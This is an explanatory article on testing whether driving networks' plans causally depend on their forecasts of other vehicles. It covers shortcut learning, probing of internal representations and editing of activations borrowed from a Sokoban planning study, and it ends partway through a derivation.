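# Correcting a driving model's forecasts to test whether its plans depend on them

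## Forecasts, plans and what it means for one to depend on the other

A driving model is a computer program, today usually a trained neural network, that drives a vehicle using observations of the road scene. That vehicle is called the ego vehicle, and any other vehicle in the scene is a surrounding vehicle. Many driving models produce both forecasts and plans. A forecast is an estimate of where a surrounding vehicle will be some seconds ahead. A plan is the future path or series of actions that the model produces for the ego vehicle.

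A driving model may contain an accurate forecast and still arrive at its plan without using it. The direct way to test whether the plan depends on the forecast is to change the forecast inside the model and see whether the plan changes as it should. Jeon, Kim and colleagues did this in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026).

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at a steady speed, and a car slightly ahead in the next lane drifts towards the lane marking and is about to cut in. A correct forecast places that car in front of the ego vehicle two seconds from now, and a sensible plan is to slow down and let a gap open.

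### What goes in and what comes out

Driving models take different inputs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists camera images, laser scans, radar, the ego vehicle's own speed and heading, maps, route commands and, in some recent systems, written instructions. Some research models use a ready-made list of the objects in the scene instead of sensor data. The output may be a steering and throttle command for the next instant, or a trajectory, which is a series of points that the vehicle should pass through. A separate controller converts the trajectory into steering and braking. A trajectory is a plan that an engineer can inspect and check for collisions. If a network outputs only the next command, any longer plan can exist only inside the network.

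In the traditional design, separate modules locate the surrounding vehicles (perception), forecast their motion (prediction), choose a path (planning) and carry it out (control). *Closing the Loop* (2025) notes that many practical systems still have this form, and *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes forecasts as an essential input to planning in the typical architecture. In such a system, the prediction module passes the planning module an explicit forecast, a set of future positions that an engineer can read or overwrite.

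Other systems go from observation to action in a single trained network, known as a driving policy. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes one example, CIL, which maps a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command such as "turn left" to a driving action without a forecasting step. The layers of such a network compute vectors in succession, and the vector a layer computes for a vehicle or a scene is called a representation. If the network forecasts the cut-in at all, the forecast is implicit, meaning that one could work out where the other car is going from the numbers in the representations. Nobody designed how the representations encode this forecast, and it isn't in a separate module.

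Many current systems lie between these two designs. UniAD, an influential network from 2023, has separate parts for detection, mapping, forecasting and planning, but its developers trained them together to improve the final plan. Such systems are usually called "end-to-end". Guan and colleagues stress that the term refers to this joint training and does not mean the network lacks internal structure.

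### Training and evaluation

Most driving policies learn by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy the recorded actions of human drivers. If the human in a recording slowed for the cut-in, training adjusts the network until it produces a similar deceleration from the same observations. The training score depends only on the action, so the network can rely on any cue that predicts the action. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies one such cue, the ego vehicle's own recent speed and acceleration. A moment after the other car begins to drift, the human driver is already braking, so a network can copy the next half-second of braking quite well from the braking so far, without using any information about the other car.

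Behaviour cloning is also prone to compounding errors. Guan and colleagues explain that when a policy strays slightly from the human's path, it enters situations that are rare in its training data, where it makes larger errors and strays further.

In reinforcement learning, the policy instead drives in a simulator, and training strengthens behaviour that earns reward, such as reaching the destination without a collision. The policy has to cope with the results of its own mistakes. But the reward, like the copying score, depends on what the vehicle does, not on how the network arrived at that behaviour.

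Evaluation comes in two main forms. In open-loop evaluation, the model plans from recorded sensor data and the evaluator compares the plan with what the human driver did. The plan does not affect the rest of the recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the model's output moves the ego vehicle in a simulation, the simulator produces the next observation, and the cycle repeats, as *NeuroNCAP* (2024) describes for its own simulator. A model that slows too late for the cut-in collides. Many simulators use log replay, in which surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does. The other car then cuts in at the recorded moment even if the ego vehicle has moved up alongside it and a real driver would have waited.

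*Closing the Loop* examines whether small gains in open-loop forecasting accuracy improve closed-loop driving. The answer must depend partly on how the planner uses its forecasts, since a better forecast cannot by itself improve a plan that doesn't use it.

### Three causal structures

There are three ways in which the scene, the forecast and the plan can hang together.

In a **chain**, the scene determines the forecast and the forecast determines the plan. The other car drifts, the model forecasts a cut-in, and the ego vehicle slows because of that forecast.

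In a **fork**, the scene determines the forecast and the plan separately. The drift still leads the model to forecast a cut-in, but the model slows for another reason, such as a learned tendency to ease off whenever a car gets close to the lane marking. Even if the forecast is accurate, deleting it would not change the driving.

A **mixture** has both routes. The habit accounts for some of the slowing and the forecast for the rest.

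Designers have built systems of all these kinds. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sequential, parallel and hybrid arrangements of modules, which correspond roughly to the chain, the fork and the mixture, and reports that all of them can reach similar open-loop planning scores. In its own parallel design, the forecasting and planning modules both use one shared set of scene features, laid out as a view from above. After training, the planning module runs with the forecasting module switched off. Similarly, the network in *Pixel State Value Network for Combined Prediction and Planning in Interactive Environments* (2023) has to produce a forecast of the other vehicles during training, to push it towards a coherent picture of the scene, but the planner does not use that forecast.

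A wiring diagram can't fully establish whether a plan depends on a forecast. If the planner runs without the forecasting module, that module's output has no influence on the plan. But the shared features may still contain an implicit forecast that the planner uses, so the modules can form a fork while the features contain a chain from forecast to plan. Conversely, a planner that receives a forecast may have learned to give it almost no weight.

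A model's driving doesn't show whether its plans depend on its forecasts either. For example, an invented model uses another car's indicator light to forecast whether that car will cut in. *I* is 1 if the indicator is flashing and 0 if it is not. The forecast *F* is 1 for "will cut in" and 0 for "will stay in its lane", and the model sets *F* = *I*. The plan is the intended change in the ego vehicle's speed, in metres per second. The table gives one rule of each kind for the plan.

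| | Chain | Fork | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for the plan | −3*F* | −3*I* | −*I* − 2*F* |
| Car signals and cuts in | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Car does not signal and stays in its lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car cuts in without signalling (forecast mistaken) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with the forecast corrected to 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |

Unless someone changes the forecast, the three models drive identically, and forecast and plan are perfectly correlated in each. When a car cuts in without signalling, all three models forecast that it will stay where it is, and all three fail to slow. In the fork, the missing signal causes both errors, so it would be a mistake to blame the bad plan on the wrong forecast.

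The point holds beyond this example. If the forecast is a fixed function of the scene, *f*(scene), and a chain's plan is *g*(forecast), then a fork whose plan is *h*(scene) = *g*(*f*(scene)) will match the chain in every scene. No amount of observed driving can then distinguish the two, whether the evaluation is open-loop or closed-loop. They differ only in the last row of the table, and filling in that row requires changing the forecast.

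### Intervention and causal dependence

Two things can rise together without one depending on the other. Ice cream sales and crime rise together, plausibly because hot weather raises both. As Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) remark in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, common sense suggests that intervening on ice cream sales would have little effect on crime.

Driving data contain many common causes of this kind. Tang and colleagues draw a causal graph of VAD, a driving network with detection, forecasting and planning stages. They observe that its information about the road and about other vehicles comes from the same scene features. If surrounding vehicles in the training data brake mostly at intersections, the network may learn to slow for intersections rather than for braking vehicles. It would then brake needlessly at empty intersections and react slowly to cars braking elsewhere.

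An intervention sets a variable inside a system to a chosen value while the rest of the system runs as usual. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(*x*). Switzerland Omics' *causal inference stats*, a set of notes on his framework, explains the notation as setting a variable to a constant. In the cut-in case, the tester leaves the scene unchanged, replaces the forecast "will stay in its lane" with "will cut in", and lets everything downstream of the forecast run as usual. The plan depends causally on the forecast if intervening on the forecast alone changes the plan.

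The size of the effect is

E[plan | do(forecast = corrected)] − E[plan | do(forecast = original)]

The formula takes the average plan when the tester sets the forecast to its correct value and subtracts the average plan when the tester sets it to the value the model computed. E stands for "expected value", here an average over the test scenes and any randomness in the model's output. For the unsignalled cut-in, the formula gives −3 for the chain, 0 for the fork and −2 for the mixture. Writing the original value back in should reproduce the original plan, which provides a simple check that the editing procedure doesn't itself distort the plan.

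To subtract one plan from another, the tester has to express each as a number or a set of coordinates, such as the intended speed two seconds ahead. If the corrections call for braking in half the scenes and speeding up in the other half, the changes can average out to zero even though every plan responded. It is safer to score each plan against what its own scene requires.

Without the "do", the first term would be the average plan in scenes where the forecast happened to be right. Those scenes also differ from the rest in other ways (in the invented model, the other car signals before it cuts in), so the comparison would mix the effect of those differences with the effect of the forecast. Tang and colleagues also distinguish observing from intervening, but they do so to train a network with fewer false associations, whereas the tests considered here examine a network that is already trained.

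A tester can run a driving model twice on exactly the same scene, once with its own forecast and once with a corrected one, and see both outcomes. In medicine, a patient either takes a drug or does not, so researchers only ever observe one of the two outcomes. *Introduction to statistical causal inference*, a set of lecture notes, uses the standard name for this difficulty, "the fundamental problem of causal inference". Researchers get round it by comparing groups.

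*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009), a review of the field, emphasises that assumptions underlie every causal conclusion. Here the tester must still assume that the intervention changed only the forecast. That is fairly easy to ensure when one module passes an explicit forecast to another, but much harder when the forecast is implicit, because the same numbers in a representation may also encode the other car's present speed or position.

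### Why correct a forecast instead of merely disturbing it

The crudest intervention is to add random noise to the forecast. If the plan changes, something downstream uses the altered numbers. This is weak evidence about forecasting, because almost any change in the plan would count as a positive result, including a meaningless swerve caused by values the network never received in training.

Correcting a forecast lets testers predict the direction in which the plan should change. If the model forecast that another car would stay in its lane, but the recording shows that it cut in, the corrected forecast should make the ego vehicle slow down. Speeding up or swerving towards the other car would count against the plan making sensible use of the forecast. Because the recording fixes the corrected value, testers cannot search for one that happens to produce the plan they want. A change in the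 expected direction is still not conclusive, because a network might brake in response to any interference. Testers can check for this with a random-label control, which is the same intervention with an arbitrary forecast in place of the correct one.

The **recovery test** replaces a mistaken forecast with the correct one and checks whether the plan improves. The **adaptiveness test** changes a forecast so that it conflicts with the ego vehicle's path and checks whether the plan avoids the conflict.

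For the adaptiveness test, suppose the car in the next lane stays there and the model correctly forecasts this. The tester replaces that forecast with a false one in which the car cuts in. If the plan depends on the forecast, it should now slow or steer away, even though nothing in the scene requires it. This test works in almost any scene with a vehicle nearby. The recovery test works only in scenes where the model's forecast was wrong, and a better model produces fewer of these. It also requires the original plan to be poor. If the ego vehicle was already slowing for a red light, the wrong forecast did no harm, so a plan that stays the same after the correction is little evidence of whether the plan depends on the forecast.

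## What can be learned without changing the forecast

Researchers had reason to distrust driving networks before anyone edited a forecast inside one, because some networks with excellent scores relied on cues that had little to do with the traffic around the car.

### Good scores from the wrong cues

The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two networks learn to drive by behaviour cloning from camera images. One network's images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings this light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network fails to brake for a pedestrian. The other network learns from the same images with the dashboard masked, so it has to rely on something else,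 such as the pedestrian. It drives well despite having less information. Researchers now usually call the first network's mistake causal confusion.

De Haan and colleagues attribute the mistake to the driver's previous action, which affects what the camera records now and resembles what the driver does next. Traces of the previous action in the recording therefore correlate with the next action without causing it. Held-out recordings contain the same correlation, so the usual test on them does not expose the problem. It appears only when the network's own actions replace the driver's.

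To check this, they added the previous action to the observations in several standard control tasks and video games. In Pong, networks given the previous action copied held-out demonstrations more accurately but earned lower rewards when they played. The paper also reproduces a driving result from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the ego vehicle's past path copied held-out driving better than a network without it, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, with wide variation).

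Later work addresses particular forms of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on networks that repeat the previous action, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze during training to discourage reliance on irrelevant cues. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) still lists copied actions among the shortcuts of learned planners, along with reliance on the ego vehicle's motion and on the route's next target point.

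A planner can get a very good open-loop score by relying on the ego vehicle's motion. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network called Ego-MLP on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Its only inputs were a driving command and the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and yaw angle. Its plans were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's path across horizons of one, two and three seconds. VAD and UniAD, which process camera images and forecast the motion of other vehicles, averaged 0.37 and 0.46 metres when their planners also received the ego vehicle's motion.

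Ego-MLP has no information about surrounding vehicles, so it cannot forecast them. Because it still matches VAD and UniAD, their low errors are not evidence that their forecasts contributed anything. Li and colleagues attribute much of this result to the data, because 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. The result also depends on the choice of score, since Ego-MLP's plans crossed the edge of the road more often than those of VAD or UniAD, and the usual distance and collision scores did not count this.

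*Driving on Memory* (2026) describes how the makers of NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, responded by filtering out scenes in which holding a constant velocity was nearly good enough. They also began scoring each plan with a short simulation instead of its distance to the human path. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, still classes the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation, because the model plans only once and nothing in the scene reacts.

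The NAVSIM score seems to predict closed-loop driving better than distance from the human path does. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.36 for distance from the human path across seven methods, which is too weak to distinguish from chance, and 0.90 for the NAVSIM score across eight. Both figures are rough because the samples are so small. Within the NAVSIM score, the part that measures progress along the route predicted closed-loop results better (0.83) than the part that measures collisions (0.45), although all eight methods had very similar collision scores.

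Closed-loop scores can also mislead. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested a baseline that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the next point of the route. On ten Bench2Drive routes it scored 48.57, against 53.42 for UniAD and 52.37 for VAD. The scores were close partly because the benchmark's own controller often replaced a network's steering with steering towards the route. Without this replacement, UniAD's score fell to 19.76, while VAD's hardly changed.

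Newer systems score above 80 on the full set of 220 routes, so the benchmark can be used to distinguish good driving from bad. Its scores don't show whether a model's plans depend on its forecasts, because a model can drive equally well whether they do (a chain) or don't (a fork).

### Altering the scene

Researchers can go beyond scores by changing the model's input. This is already an intervention, but it changes the scene instead of the forecast.

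When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank camera images, its detection score fell to zero, which left it with no usable basis for forecasting other vehicles. Yet its average planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images intact and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. On nuScenes, VAD's plans therefore depended far more on the ego vehicle's speed than on anything in the images. The images still mattered in some scenes, since the collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54% when they were blank. As a remedy, *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) proposes a network with a separate branch that has to plan from the scene without access to the ego vehicle's motion.

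Deleting individual road users is a more selective experiment than blanking the cameras, which removes everything at once. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to watch scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, and mark every vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian that could have influenced the ego vehicle's driver. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if at least one of them marked it. On average, only 13% of road users counted as relevant.

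Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the irrelevant road users and asked several networks to predict the ego vehicle's path, which should not have changed. Each network proposed six paths, and its error was the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. The absolute change in this error, averaged over all scenes, was 0.07 to 0.23 metres, or 25–38% of the original error, depending on the network. The error changed very little in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a small number.

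These averages measure instability more than lost accuracy, because the error often fell. For MultiPath++, one of the networks, the error fell in 43% of scenes, and the mean error rose by only 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. The networks also distinguished relevant from irrelevant road users to some extent, since deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 metres on average, compared with 0.051 metres for deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones.

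Roelofs and colleagues suggest several explanations. A network may have learned to rely on incidental features of its training data, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. It may perform poorly in nearly empty scenes because its training data contained few of them. Or it may infer where the road goes from the positions of other vehicles instead of from the map. In support of the last explanation, they found cases in which a network's predicted paths broke the rules of the road when they removed the irrelevant vehicles.

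Later researchers tried to make networks less sensitive to irrelevant road users. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) introduces a network that estimates which road users influence one another and restricts its attention accordingly. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) measures how much each surrounding road user contributes to a predicted path. Both papers deal with which road users affect the output, but a road user can affect it through its present position alone, without any forecast of where it is going.

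### The networks that Jeon and colleagues tested

Jeon and colleagues both removed vehicles and examined the network's internals. They used three driving models trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains more than 400,000 nine-second scenes, recorded at ten steps per second, with up to 128 cars each. For two of the models, they left out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses, which their simulator could not handle, and kept about 90,000.

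The behaviour-cloning policy has 1.4 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its inputs are lists of numbers describing the ego vehicle, the surrounding vehicles and the 200 nearest road points over the last five steps. It doesn't use camera images, so errors in detecting vehicles don't affect the results. The network turns each vehicle into a vector, combines information across the vectors in attention layers, and outputs a probability distribution over the ego vehicle's next action. Because it outputs only this distribution, any forecast or longer plan it has is implicit.

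The reinforcement-learning policy has 1.2 million parameters, learned by driving in simulation, and receives only the current step. SMART, the third model, is a published system that predicts the trajectories of up to 32 vehicles from the last 11 steps. It has no designated ego vehicle, so Jeon and colleagues picked one vehicle as the ego and treated its nearest neighbour as the surrounding vehicle. "Plan" has a looser meaning for SMART because the model predicts both vehicles in the same way.

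Jeon and colleagues trained the behaviour-cloning policy on between 100 and 80,000 scenes and the reinforcement-learning policy on between 100 and 10,000. In closed-loop tests on unseen scenes, behaviour cloning stopped improving consistently after about 10,000 scenes. At that point, its collision rate with other vehicles was 7.3%, and it covered 81% of the distance to its goal on average. With the same number of scenes, reinforcement learning had a collision rate of 2.3% and covered 99% of the distance.

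### Emptying the road

Jeon and colleagues then removed a random share of the surrounding vehicles from 10,000 test scenes and let the two policies drive again. When the ego vehicle was alone on the road, both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, although driving should be easier with fewer vehicles to avoid. Policies trained on more scenes deteriorated less.

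Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies partly rely on surrounding vehicles in a spurious way, and they suspect that the training data contain too few empty roads. The explanations that Roelofs and colleagues offered also apply here. A policy would run off the road when other cars disappear if it uses those cars to locate the road, or if its representations become erratic in any unfamiliar scene. The removal test does not distinguish between these two faults.

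Deleting a car also fails to isolate the forecast, because it removes the car's present position, its speed and every forecast of its motion at once, along with any habit that the car's presence would have triggered. In the previous section's invented model, which uses a car's indicator light *I* to produce the forecast *F*, deleting a signalling car sets both *I* and *F* to 0. The plan then changes from −3 to 0 whether the model is a chain, a fork or a mixture. A changed plan therefore shows that the car mattered, but not whether the forecast did.

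### Reading forecasts with linear probes

Jeon and colleagues trained linear probes to find out whether the networks contain forecasts. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's representation while the network stays fixed.

They began by laying a grid of 8 by 8 cells over the area around the ego vehicle. It extends 50 metres in each direction, so each cell is 12.5 metres square, and each of the 64 cells is one label. For every surrounding vehicle, they recorded the cell that it occupied 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps later, or one to four seconds ahead. They then took the vector *g* that a layer computes for that vehicle (128 numbers in the behaviour-cloning policy) and trained a probe to name the future cell from *g*. In a standard linear classifier, each cell *l* has its own list of weights *w*ₗ and a constant *b*ₗ, and the probability of that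 cell is

P(*l*) = exp(*w*ₗ·*g* + *b*ₗ) / Σₖ exp(*w*ₖ·*g* + *b*ₖ)

Training adjusts only the weights and constants. Jeon and colleagues call the result a surrounding-vehicle probe. An ego probe works the same way but predicts which cell the ego vehicle will occupy, and they treat its output as a reading of the plan.

They scored the probes with macro F1. For one cell, precision is the share of the probe's guesses of that cell that are right, and recall is the share of vehicles ending up in that cell that the probe finds. F1 combines the two as

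F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average over cells, so a cell that vehicles seldom enter counts as much as a busy one.

For the behaviour-cloning policy, the macro F1 of surrounding-vehicle probes stayed below 10% at every training size, while that of ego probes exceeded 50%. Macro F1 can be this low even when a probe is often right. If half of all vehicles end up in one cell and a probe always names that cell, it is right half the time, but its F1 is 67% for that cell and 0 for the other 63, which gives a macro F1 of about 1%. The score also treats a guess in a neighbouring cell as just as wrong as one on the far side of the grid. The ego vehicle's position is also easier to predict, because it always starts from the centre of the grid, whereas surrounding vehicles may start anywhere.

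A probe's raw score can also be high when the network makes no forecast. If a representation contains a car's position and velocity, the probe can combine them to estimate where the car will be. Jeon and colleagues therefore trained a second set of probes directly on the network's inputs and subtracted their scores from those of the first set. The difference, which they call the gain, measures how much easier it is to read future positions from the network's representations than from its inputs. The table gives the gains of the surrounding-vehicle probes in percentage points of macro F1.

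| Training scenes | Behaviour cloning, 1 s ahead | Behaviour cloning, 4 s ahead | Reinforcement learning, 1 s ahead | Reinforcement learning, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| 80,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | not trained | not trained |

In the behaviour-cloning policy, the one-second gain rises until about 10,000 scenes and then levels off, much as driving performance does. A gain of 7 points out of a total below 10 means the probe on raw input scored under 3%, so most of what the probe could read came from the network's processing. Some of the early rise may have occurred because the probes for larger training sets also learned from many more examples, 140 million for the largest set compared with 235,000 for the smallest.

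The probes' accuracy never improved much four seconds ahead, and the gains varied by type of motion. One second ahead, with 80,000 scenes, accuracy improved by 11.5 percentage points for vehicles going straight, 8.3 for turning vehicles and 5.2 for reversing ones. Better forecasts for vehicles going straight are of little help when a car is about to cut in.

The reinforcement-learning results are harder to reconcile with the idea that better driving comes from better forecasts. Between 1,000 and 10,000 scenes, the policy's collision rate fell from 6.0% to 2.3%, while its gain at three seconds fell from 7.0 points to 0.6 and its gain at four seconds disappeared. The detailed figures at 10,000 scenes do not support the paper's statement, in its main text, that this policy largely maintains its gain at longer horizons and stays ahead of behaviour cloning. SMART kept a steady gain from one to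 four seconds, which is consistent with its training to predict whole trajectories.

Jeon and colleagues also compared the probability that each probe gave to a vehicle's correct cell with that vehicle's distance from the ego vehicle one second later. With only 100 training scenes, the two had little relation. With 10,000 or more, the network's advantage over raw input was larger for vehicles that would be close. But among nearby vehicles, the advantage was about the same for those moving away as for those approaching, so the networks had not learned to single out the cars that posed a danger.

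### The last second before a collision

Forecasts matter most in dangerous situations, so Jeon and colleagues examined the probes' outputs before simulated collisions. For each cell, they averaged the predicted probability that a surrounding vehicle would be there, both over a short window before the crash (*w*) and over whole episodes (*a*). They then calculated the relative difference, (*w* − *a*)/*a*, which is positive when the probe assigns the cell a higher probability than usual. They did this at 40, 30, 20 and 10 steps before impact and excluded cells with fewer than 100 collisions.

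An early forecast of the crash would appear as a strong signal close to the ego vehicle three or four seconds before it happened. In the behaviour-cloning policy, the signal was weak and scattered until the last 10 steps, when it concentrated around the ego vehicle. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, though it crashed so rarely that many cells had too little data.

Jeon and colleagues judge that one second is too late to avoid a collision effectively. Hard braking at about 8 metres per second squared would slow the car by about 29 kilometres per hour in that time, which can make a crash less severe but often will not prevent it. Their judgment is plausible, and it identifies a specific fault that a collision rate would not reveal.

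The evidence is still weaker than it first appears. A car one second from impact is usually already close, so a probe that detected little more than the car's current position would produce much the same pattern. The probes are also poor at long horizons in ordinary traffic, so a faint signal four seconds before a crash may partly reflect that general weakness. The analysis also covers only episodes that ended in a collision. To link late forecasts to crashes, one would also want to know whether the signal came earlier in similar situations where the policy avoided a collision.

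Even a clear difference of that kind would show only a correlation, because the model's difficulty with an unusual manoeuvre could cause both the late forecast and the bad plan.

### Information that is present but unused

The same limit applies to every probe score. In the invented model, a probe could read the forecast *F* perfectly from the chain, the fork and the mixture, even though the fork's plan doesn't depend on it. Training doesn't prevent a network from carrying information that has no effect on its actions. A low score is inconclusive too, because later layers may use a forecast encoded in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

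Comparing layers gives only a hint about whether the plan uses the forecasts. In the behaviour-cloning policy, future positions of surrounding vehicles were easier to read from the earlier layer. With 5,000 or more training scenes, the ego vehicle's position one second ahead was easier to read from the later layer. This would fit a network that turns forecasts into a plan, but it would fit equally well a network that computes the plan from other features while the forecasts fade. The pattern also doesn't hold at four seconds, where the ego vehicle's position was easier to read from the earlier layer.

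UniAD may be a real example of a model whose plans make little use of its forecasts. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues say that it handles perception and prediction well but that its planning stage makes little use of the resulting features, which they say may explain its low score without the controller's help. They give no measurements. If they are right, probes would find good forecasts in UniAD, but correcting a mistaken one would barely change its plan.

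## How a corrected forecast is written into a driving network

When a prediction module outputs an explicit forecast, a tester can overwrite it. But two of the three models that Jeon and colleagues tested, the behaviour-cloning and reinforcement-learning policies, output only the ego vehicle's actions. Any forecast they make exists only as a pattern in the network's internal vectors, so correcting it means changing a vector until it encodes a different future. The third model, SMART, does output trajectories for surrounding vehicles, but Jeon and colleagues edited its internal vectors too. They adapted their editing method from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

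The method uses a linear probe to write an answer into the vector that the probe normally reads. Adding the probe's weights for that answer to the vector raises the answer's score, and the tester can then check whether the rest of the network responds.

### Changing the plans of a Sokoban-playing network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Bush and colleagues studied a network, or agent, that learned the game by reinforcement learning and solves 97.3% of unseen levels. It has no built-in simulator of the game and no search procedure like those in chess programs. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether it had learned to plan anyway. They define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences and acting on the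 result.

The agent is convenient to edit because each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square, laid out like the board. A tester can change what the agent represents about one square by editing the 32 numbers at that position. The agent updates its numbers three times before each move.

Bush and colleagues first trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe chooses among five answers, the four directions and "never". For box pushes, probes on the middle layer reached an F1 between 0.91 and 0.99 for each answer, whereas probes of the same size on the raw board scored zero for three of the four directions. The surrounding-vehicle probes in the behaviour-cloning driving policy were far less accurate, although they had to choose among 64 cells.

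Bush and colleagues then drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board and watched them change. The arrows tend to form connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, they first ran down a corridor that the box would have blocked, but a few updates later they followed a longer route that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the arrows matched its later moves increasingly well over the extra updates.

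All of this is what one would expect from an agent that plans, but the arrows could reflect what the agent is about to do without influencing it. To test for influence, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. They tried to make it take the long one by editing individual squares:

*g′*(*x*, *y*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) + *w*ₖ

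Here *g*(*x*, *y*) is the list of 32 numbers for the square at column *x* and row *y*, *w*ₖ is the probe's list of weights for answer *k*, and *g′*(*x*, *y*) is the edited list. At every step, they added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent stepped onto it. In other levels, they used the same method to send a box the long way round.

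Each set contained 200 levels, made from 25 designs, each in eight reflected or rotated versions. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, Bush and colleagues repeated the edits with vectors that came from untrained, randomly initialised probes and were scaled to a similar length. The table gives success rates averaged over five probes of each kind.

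| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors did better than the random ones everywhere, and the decoded arrows also switched to the long route in the examples Bush and colleagues show. But the random vectors did surprisingly well. For the agent's route, their success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across the five attempts, so some of them must have worked in a large share of the levels. Perhaps any strong disturbance along the short route is sometimes enough to keep the agent off it. Without the random vectors as a control, a reader might have attributed the whole 90.1% in layer 2 to the meaning of the trained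 vectors.

These edits replaced a good plan with a worse one. Bush and colleagues also tried the reverse, which is closer to the recovery test in driving. They built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor the agent needs to enter later. The agent solves none of these levels unaided, but it solves most if it has to stand still for a few steps first. Adding a direction vector for the agent's path into the corridor, or for moving the box out of the way, let the agent solve levels it would otherwise fail.

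Which vector worked better depended on the layer. In layer 2, the vector for the agent's path was highly successful, while the vector for the box did no better than a random one. In layer 3, the box vector was much more successful than the path vector.

### Applying the method to traffic

Jeon and colleagues edit the forecast for a surrounding vehicle and check whether the ego vehicle's plan changes. The procedure has five steps:

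1. Run the driving model on a scene up to an early attention layer. This produces one vector for each vehicle.
2. Choose a surrounding vehicle, *o*, and take its vector, *g*ₒ, which has 128 numbers.
3. Choose the grid cell that *o* should occupy at each horizon. In a recovery test, this is the cell that it really went on to occupy. In an adaptiveness test, it is a cell on the ego vehicle's predicted path.
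4. Add the probe weights for those cells to *g*ₒ.
5. Run the remaining layers and read the ego vehicle's plan with the ego probe.

The formula for step 4 is

*g′*ₒ = *g*ₒ + (α/|*S*|) Σₛ *w*ₗˢ

*S* is the set of horizons, which are 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps ahead (one to four seconds), and |*S*| is their number, 4. *s* is one of these horizons, and *l* is the label of the chosen cell in the 64-cell grid. A moving car usually occupies different cells at different times, so *l* can change with *s*, although the notation doesn't show this. *w*ₗˢ is the list of 128 weights that the surrounding-vehicle probe for horizon *s* uses to score cell *l*. The tester adds up these lists over all the horizons (Σₛ) and divides by |*S*| to get an average, and α sets how strongly to push. The result, *g′*ₒ, replaces *g*ₒ.

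Jeon and colleagues write step 5 as *h′* = *f*(*g′*) and *p′* = *e*(*h′*). Here *g′* is the full set of vehicle vectors with only *g*ₒ changed, *f* is the part of the network after the edit, and *h′* is the later-layer representation that *f* produces. The ego probe *e* turns *h′* into *p′*, a prediction of the cell the ego vehicle will occupy. Comparing *p′* with *p*, the prediction made without the edit, shows whether the plan changed.

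The edit does not change the ego vehicle's vector at the layer where it is applied, so it can affect the ego vehicle's plan only if later layers pass information from *o*'s vector to the ego vehicle's representation, as attention layers can.

A little algebra shows what the edit does to the surrounding-vehicle probe. The edit changes the score for any cell *k* at horizon *t* by

(α/|*S*|) Σₛ *w*ₖᵗ·*w*ₗˢ
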